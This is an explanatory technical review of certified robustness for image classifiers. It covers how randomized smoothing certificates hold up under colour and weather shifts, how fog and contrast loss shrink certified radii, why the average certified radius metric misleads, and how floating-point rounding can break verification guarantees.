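With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2Φ(0.1) − 1, or about 0.08. If the model's accuracy with the added noise is 85% before the shift, it is at least about 77% afterwards. For small shifts, each further 0.01 of average change lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

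The fourth step allows some images to change far more than others. Suppose that 1% of the images move by a distance of 10 and the rest stay the same. The average change is 0.1, so the guarantee is still 77%, but accuracy can fall by at most one point because 99% of the images have not changed. The eight-point loss that the guarantee allows is close to the largest possible loss only when the change is spread fairly evenly across the images.

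Using only one noisy copy makes the method fast, since each prediction takes one run of the network, but less accurate. If 70% of an image's noisy copies get the correct label, a majority vote would almost always be right, while a single copy is right only 70% of the time. In the experiments, certifying the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 100,000 noisy samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds, less than the time Cohen and colleagues needed for one ImageNet image.

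The certificate also applies to attacks. An attacker with a limited average budget could leave hard-to-change images alone and use the budget on the most vulnerable ones. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was far higher than an undefended network's accuracy under this kind of attack.

### Colour, hue, brightness and saturation

For natural changes, Kumar and colleagues measure distance by the settings of the transformation, as in the brightness certificates of the previous section. They tested ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate powers of two, then rescales the image so its largest value is 1. For example, settings of 1, −1 and 0 double the red, halve the green and leave the blue unchanged before rescaling. With Gaussian noise added to the settings, the guaranteed accuracy falls as the average shift grows, following the formula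 above.

Another kind of randomisation removes the dependence on ε. The model keeps only one randomly chosen colour channel and rescales it, so multiplying that channel by any amount has no effect. The certified accuracy is then 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, but the network can no longer use colour.

A hue is an angle on the colour wheel, and a hue shift turns every pixel's hue by the same angle. If the model first turns every hue by the same completely random angle, the noisy copies have the same distribution before and after the shift, so the guaranteed accuracy is again the same for every shift.

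Brightness and saturation have no such symmetry, so the model draws both settings uniformly from a range of width a. An average shift of ε then lowers the guarantee by ε/a, up to a maximum of 100%. If a is 1 and the average shift is 0.1, the guarantee falls by ten percentage points. A wider range of noise reduces this loss but makes the images harder to recognise.

In many cases, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than what an ordinary network achieved under random shifts of the same size. For small shifts, it was also fairly close to the measured accuracy of a network trained on such changes. These guarantees are useful, but they cover some of the simplest changes that light and cameras cause.

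### What the certificate assumes

The certificate assumes that the shift changes images but not their labels. This assumption fails if fog makes an object impossible to identify. It also fails if the proportions of the classes change, because some images in the new population could then not be paired with an original image of the same label, and the distance between the populations would be infinite. The certificate therefore could not cover the retinal scans tested by Kalita and Singh, even if every scan were perfectly sharp, because drusen were more common in the test set.

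The distance measure also has to fit the shift. Under the colour measure, two images are infinitely far apart unless a colour shift turns one exactly into the other, so the guarantee does not cover a shift that also adds faint sensor noise to every image. The ℓ2 distance between pixels is always finite, but often too large to be useful. Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1, as in the earlier example, changes it by an ℓ2 distance of 5.54. At σ = 0.5, this makes ψ almost exactly 1, which leaves no guaranteed accuracy. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed distance measures may not suit more complicated shifts, and name weather patterns as a problem for future work.

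### Estimating ε in use

The theorem gives no way to find ε, so someone has to measure or assume it. The most reliable way would be to compare matching images. An engineer could photograph the same scenes in ordinary and altered conditions, or place a card of known colour in view and calculate the colour shift from its appearance. The average distance between paired images is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, apart from sampling error, because the Wasserstein distance is the smallest such average over all valid pairings.

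The sampling error can be significant. Suppose that 1,000 randomly chosen images have an average colour shift of 0.1, and that no shift can be larger than 1. A standard inequality adds about 0.04 to the average at 95% confidence, so ε is at most about 0.14 and the guaranteed accuracy falls from 77% to 74%.

The size of a shift is much harder to estimate without matching images. An engineer could compare last summer's pictures with this winter's, but the distance between them would be far too large because it would mostly reflect differences in the scenes. If the engineer can collect and label a few hundred winter pictures, measuring the accuracy on them directly would be simpler. The certificate is more useful when labels are unavailable, or when the engineer wants a guarantee for a shift that has not happened yet.

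If the assumed ε is too large, the guarantee is still true but lower than it needs to be. If it is too small, the guarantee may be false. An engineer who assumes 0.1 when the true average shift is 0.3 will promise 77% accuracy, although the theorem supports only about 61%. The engineer cannot detect this mistake from the network's output, and would have to keep measuring the shift while the system is in use. The guarantee also covers only the period over which the shift is averaged. If the shift averages 0.1 over a year but 0.5 in December, the 77% still holds for the year, but the guarantee for December alone is about 47%.

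## How a certified network can still fail

A network with large certified radii on clean test images may have much smaller ones on foggy images. The theorem behind randomized smoothing holds for any input, so a certificate for a foggy image is as valid as one for a clear image. But the radius depends on how often the network gives noisy copies of the image the same label, and fog can make those labels less consistent.

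### Certificates on corrupted images

Sun, Mehra and colleagues measured this effect in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), using CIFAR-10-C, the standard set of artificially corrupted pictures. They compared three ways to train a base classifier for smoothing: Gaussian noise alone; SmoothAdv, the adversarial training of Salman and colleagues; and MACER, which also trains the network directly for a larger certified radius.

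Their measure was the average certified radius (ACR). Each correctly classified image contributes its radius, and every other image contributes zero. If three images have radii of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 and the network misclassifies a fourth, the ACR is 0.35. The table gives the ACR at σ = 0.25, averaged over five severities of each corruption:

| Test images | Gaussian noise training | SmoothAdv | MACER |
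|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.519 | 0.539 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 0.483 | 0.509 |
| JPEG compression | 0.440 | 0.483 | 0.503 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.451 | 0.477 |
| Snow | 0.394 | 0.418 | 0.443 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.361 | 0.381 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| Contrast loss | 0.137 | 0.175 | 0.185 |

Gaussian noise and JPEG compression lowered the average certified radius by at most 7%. Frost lowered it by 25% to 30%, fog by 57% to 59%, and contrast loss by 66% to 70%.

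*A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* reports a headline drop of "up to" 54%. The published version gives that number in both the text and a figure caption, but the caption in the 2021 preprint says 56%. The 54% is an average over brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast at the highest severity, so it understates the damage from fog and contrast loss.

### Spatial frequency

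Sun and colleagues explain the pattern through spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. The Fourier transform splits any picture into a sum of striped wave patterns. Broad stripes have a low frequency and represent large shapes and gradual shading, while narrow stripes have a high frequency and represent fine texture. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, the narrowest stripes alternate between light and dark from pixel to pixel, repeating 16 times across the width.

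The researchers sorted the 15 corruptions into three groups by the frequencies they mainly affect:

- **High:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, pixelation and JPEG compression.
- **Middle:** four kinds of blur, and elastic stretching.
- **Low:** brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast.

To check that the weakness was not limited to these corruptions, they added a single wave pattern with an ℓ2 size of 4 to each of 200 test images and calculated the ACR. They repeated this for every frequency and direction to map the network's weak points. For all three training methods, the ACR was high for narrow stripes but below 0.3 for medium and broad ones.

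Training on Gaussian noise may cause this weakness. In natural photographs, low-frequency waves are much stronger than high-frequency ones. Under the power law that Sun and colleagues use, a wave that repeats 16 times across the picture is 1/256 as strong as one that repeats once. Gaussian noise adds about the same amount at every frequency, so it hides fine texture but hardly changes large shapes. A network trained on it probably learns to ignore fine texture and rely on large shapes and shading, which fog and contrast loss alter.

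Noise training cannot fully explain this weakness, because Sun and colleagues also found it in a ResNet-18 that was trained and certified with interval and linear bounds instead of Gaussian noise. At a radius of 0.25, that network's certified accuracy fell from 39.1% on clean images to 24.9% on the low-frequency group, a relative loss of 36%. A smoothed ResNet-18 fell from 65.0% to 42.8%, a relative loss of 34%.

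Some of the loss in certified radius is also unavoidable. Halving the contrast of every picture halves the ℓ2 distance between any two of them, so even a perfect classifier would have to change its label within half the distance. Smoothing is affected further because its noise stays the same, which makes it twice as strong relative to the picture. Sun and colleagues conclude that the certified methods are at fault, because the best uncertified networks still classify these corrupted images accurately. That accuracy is good evidence that the objects remain recognisable, but it does not require large distances between classes, so it does not show how much of the lost radius better training could recover.

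Bound-based training can also help with some corruptions. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of such methods, tested networks on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits. Most certified networks kept more of their clean accuracy than ordinary networks did, but under brightness changes both they and adversarially trained networks did worse than ordinary ones. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not reliably do better on the corrupted digits.

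### Attempts to restore the radius

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose FourierMix, which alters the training images at every frequency. It splits an image into waves, randomly strengthens or weakens each wave by up to 60%, and shifts it by up to an eighth of a cycle. It then blends the result with the original image and rotated or stretched copies. A consistency penalty also trains the network to give the same prediction for all versions of an image, with and without Gaussian noise.

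On CIFAR-10-C, this raised the average ACR from 0.363 to 0.460. Most of the gain came from the consistency penalty, since Gaussian noise training with a simpler version of the penalty reached 0.439. The ACR in fog rose from 0.187 to 0.275, still 49% below the improved network's ACR on clean images. On ImageNet, the ACR in fog was only 0.013 with Gaussian noise training and 0.041 with the best version of FourierMix, compared with 0.600 and 0.751 on clean images. Adapting the network to 500 corrupted images before certification did not help.

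*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) later reported a slightly better average ACR of 0.475 on the same benchmark. Its method, CAT-RS, requires less robustness on images that are hard for the network and trains against especially harmful noise on easy ones. Fog and contrast loss remained the worst corruptions, with ACRs of 0.293 and 0.228.

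Their results also show how fog lowers the ACR. With ordinary Gaussian noise training, fog reduced the share of images that the smoothed network could certify with the correct label from 76.6% to 52.4%. It also reduced the average radius of those certificates from about 0.55 to 0.38.

Compared with Gaussian noise training, CAT-RS raised the average certified radius (ACR) in fog by almost half, but it did not raise the share of foggy images with a correct certified label, which was 51.4%. It only enlarged the certified radii of images that were already easy to classify.

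### What the average hides

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using the average certified radius (ACR) because the radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA), rises steeply as pA, the winning label's share of the noisy copies, approaches 1. Raising that share from 99% to 99.9% on an easy image adds as much to the ACR as raising it from zero to more than 75% on a hard one.

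A useless classifier can therefore have a high ACR. Suppose that half the test images show cats and half show dogs, and a classifier labels everything "cat". With the usual 100,000 noisy copies of each image, every cat gets the largest possible radius, about 3.8σ, and every dog counts as zero, so the ACR is about 1.9σ. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image has an ACR of only 1.28σ, although its majority vote is always right.

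To test whether this bias mattered in practice, the researchers trained networks to neglect hard images. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0, this raised the best average certified radius (ACR) from 0.815 to 0.844. But only 42.0% of images received a correct certified label at any radius, compared with 51.5% for plain Gaussian noise training. The researchers recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of pA.

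The finding about fog does not depend on the ACR, since certified accuracy at a fixed radius fell too. However, the networks tested were small by current standards, and there appears to be no comparable test of the large pretrained classifiers that researchers now combine with denoisers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports larger ℓ2 certificates for such systems, but it addresses the shift caused by the denoiser, not by weather.

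### Constant predictions and correct ones

The classifier that labels everything "cat" also shows a problem with the certificates themselves. Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate gives a safe distance to the nearest input with a different label, which is not the same as the distance to the nearest mistake. Their example is a randomised classifier that ignores its input and outputs one particular class with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5, smoothing would give every image a certified radius of about 0.34. These certificates are all true because the label never changes, but they give the user no information about the image.

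An image that an attacker has already changed can still receive a certificate. Suppose an attacker moves a panda photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 2, to a point where the network labels 95% of noisy copies "gibbon". With noise of σ = 0.5, the user receives the label "gibbon" with a certified radius of 0.82. The certificate is correct because every image within 0.82 of the altered photograph also gets the label "gibbon", but the original photograph is outside that radius.

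The radius would rule out this kind of attack only if the user knew that nobody could have changed the image by 0.82 or more, and the certificate does not show that.

Cullen and colleagues go further and claim that the only reliable, actionable information from current methods is the absence of a certificate. This seems too strong. If some other part of the system limits the attacker's changes, a certificate proves that those changes did not affect the label. A missing certificate is also ambiguous, because it may mean only that the method could not find a proof. Their warning about secrecy is more convincing, because an attacker who can see the radius knows not to search inside it and can start farther out.

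Certified accuracy partly addresses the problem of constant predictions, because it counts only correct predictions. On ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of 10%. But researchers need the true labels of the test images to calculate certified accuracy, and someone using the network does not know the true label of a new image.

Certified accuracy also differs from the probability that a certified label is right. Suppose a network certifies its labels for 600 of 1,000 test images, and 540 of those labels are correct. Its certified accuracy is 54%, but its certified labels are right 90% of the time. A network that certifies all 1,000 labels and gets 540 right has the same certified accuracy, but its certified labels are right only 54% of the time.

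Researchers could easily publish the second figure as well. It would still be an average over images like those in the test set, so it might not hold in fog. It would also not protect against an attacker who chooses images from the wrong 10%.

### Rounding errors

A proof usually concerns a network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) gives 2⁵³ again, because the format has no room for the last digit. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is therefore 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts 2⁵³ before adding 1.

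*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes soundness for a network computed in exact arithmetic from soundness for the network as deployed. Good verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, so their bounds are correct for the exact network. The deployed network, however, may add numbers in a different order or with fewer digits, and its output can then fall outside those bounds. On parallel hardware the order can vary from run to run, so the same image may get slightly different scores.

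The researchers built networks with a hidden component that detects the order or precision of the calculations and changes the network's behaviour on particular hardware. Every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks' behaviour correctly. The attacker must control the network's weights, so the result is a strong reason not to rely on a certificate for a network from an untrusted supplier. It is much weaker evidence that an honestly built network will fail by accident, because rounding usually changes the scores too little to matter unless two classes are almost tied.

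An attacker who controls only the input can exploit rounding too. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search that found adversarial examples inside the certified radius of linear models and of a neural network certified by a prominent verifier. As a defence, the paper proposes tracking rounding errors through the calculation as intervals. Szász and colleagues instead suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point and so has a known maximum rounding error.

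Rounding affects randomized smoothing in a different way. The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images, because a copy in the overlap could have come from either. On a computer, rounding can reveal which image it came from. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows this with a single pixel of brightness a = 210/255, or about 0.82. Its classifier subtracts a from a noisy value x, adds it back, and checks whether the result is exactly x. The check would always succeed in exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, it practically always succeeds if the noise was added to a, but only 46% of the time if the noise was added to zero.

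With σ = 0.5, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around the point 0.82. But at 0, well inside that radius, the majority vote gives the other label. Voráček and Hein extended the trick to whole images, constructing a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images (sorted into two classes), although every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use this method to pass a certification test if it knew the test images in advance.

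Voráček and Hein provide a corrected procedure that closes this gap and takes almost no extra time for ordinary digital images. It hardly changed the certificates for the normally trained classifiers they tested, so there is little reason to think that rounding has seriously inflated published results.

### Steps before the network and changes outside the set

The certified radius applies to the numbers that enter the network, which may differ from those in the camera's file. Suppose software doubles the width and height of a picture by copying each pixel into a block of four. Any change to the file appears four times, which doubles its ℓ2 size. A certified radius of 0.5 at the network's input therefore covers changes of only 0.25 to the original file. Standardising pixel values by dividing them by 0.25, a common step, would reduce the covered distance by another factor of four. Engineers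 can avoid this mistake by certifying the network together with every such step.

An attacker may also measure changes differently from the certificate. The standard ℓ∞ attack on a CIFAR-10 picture can change each value by up to eight brightness steps, which can amount to an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, far outside a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate for two steps does not cover a three-step change to a single value, even though the ℓ2 size of that change is only about 0.012.

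Cullen and colleagues list other attacks that these certificates were never meant to cover. Someone might steal the model, or tamper with the training data so that the network reacts to a hidden trigger. A company that assumes "certified" means "secure" might neglect these threats.

### The case for certificates

Defenders of certification can accept most of these points and still argue that partial protection is better than none. Later attacks have broken many ordinary defences, but a certificate covers every attack within its perturbation set, including ones nobody has invented yet. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but expect the word "guarantee" to make companies complacent. Their paper supports this prediction by argument and by analogy with privacy technology, not with a study of companies that use certified networks. Stating the perturbation set and the radius next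 to every guarantee would reduce the risk of complacency.

Certificates also make comparisons fairer, because a new attack can lower a network's measured accuracy under attack but not a valid certified accuracy. Researchers still have to test the methods under equal conditions. In published results for MNIST at an ℓ∞ size of 0.3, plain interval training left 8% more images uncertified than the best newer method. *CTBENCH* implemented and tuned the methods in the same way, and the gap shrank to 2.5%. Cullen and colleagues praise the annual verification competition for controlling such conditions, but note that it does not include smoothing or Lipschitz methods.

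Some Lipschitz networks have an extra output for abstaining, which they use whenever an image is too close to the boundary between two classes. Any two images within a distance ε of each other then get the same label, unless the network abstains on at least one of them. If the network labels the original image correctly, an attacker who can move it by at most ε can cause an abstention but not a wrong label. The check doesn't require the true label and adds little time to an ordinary prediction.

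A system could also monitor the radii of incoming images. Fog more than halved the ACR in the tests by Sun and colleagues, so a sudden fall in the average radius might warn an operator that conditions have changed. None of these studies tested such an alarm, and it would miss an attacked image with a large radius. A second certified network has limited value as a backup because certified networks tend to fail on the same images. Of 10,000 MNIST test images, 452 had no valid certificate from any of six networks in *CTBENCH*, whereas independent failures would have left almost none.

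Abstentions and alarms are useful only if something safe happens next. A hospital can send an uncertified scan to a specialist, who may need a few minutes to read it. A car in fog has to slow down or hand control to its driver within seconds, and the driver may not be ready.
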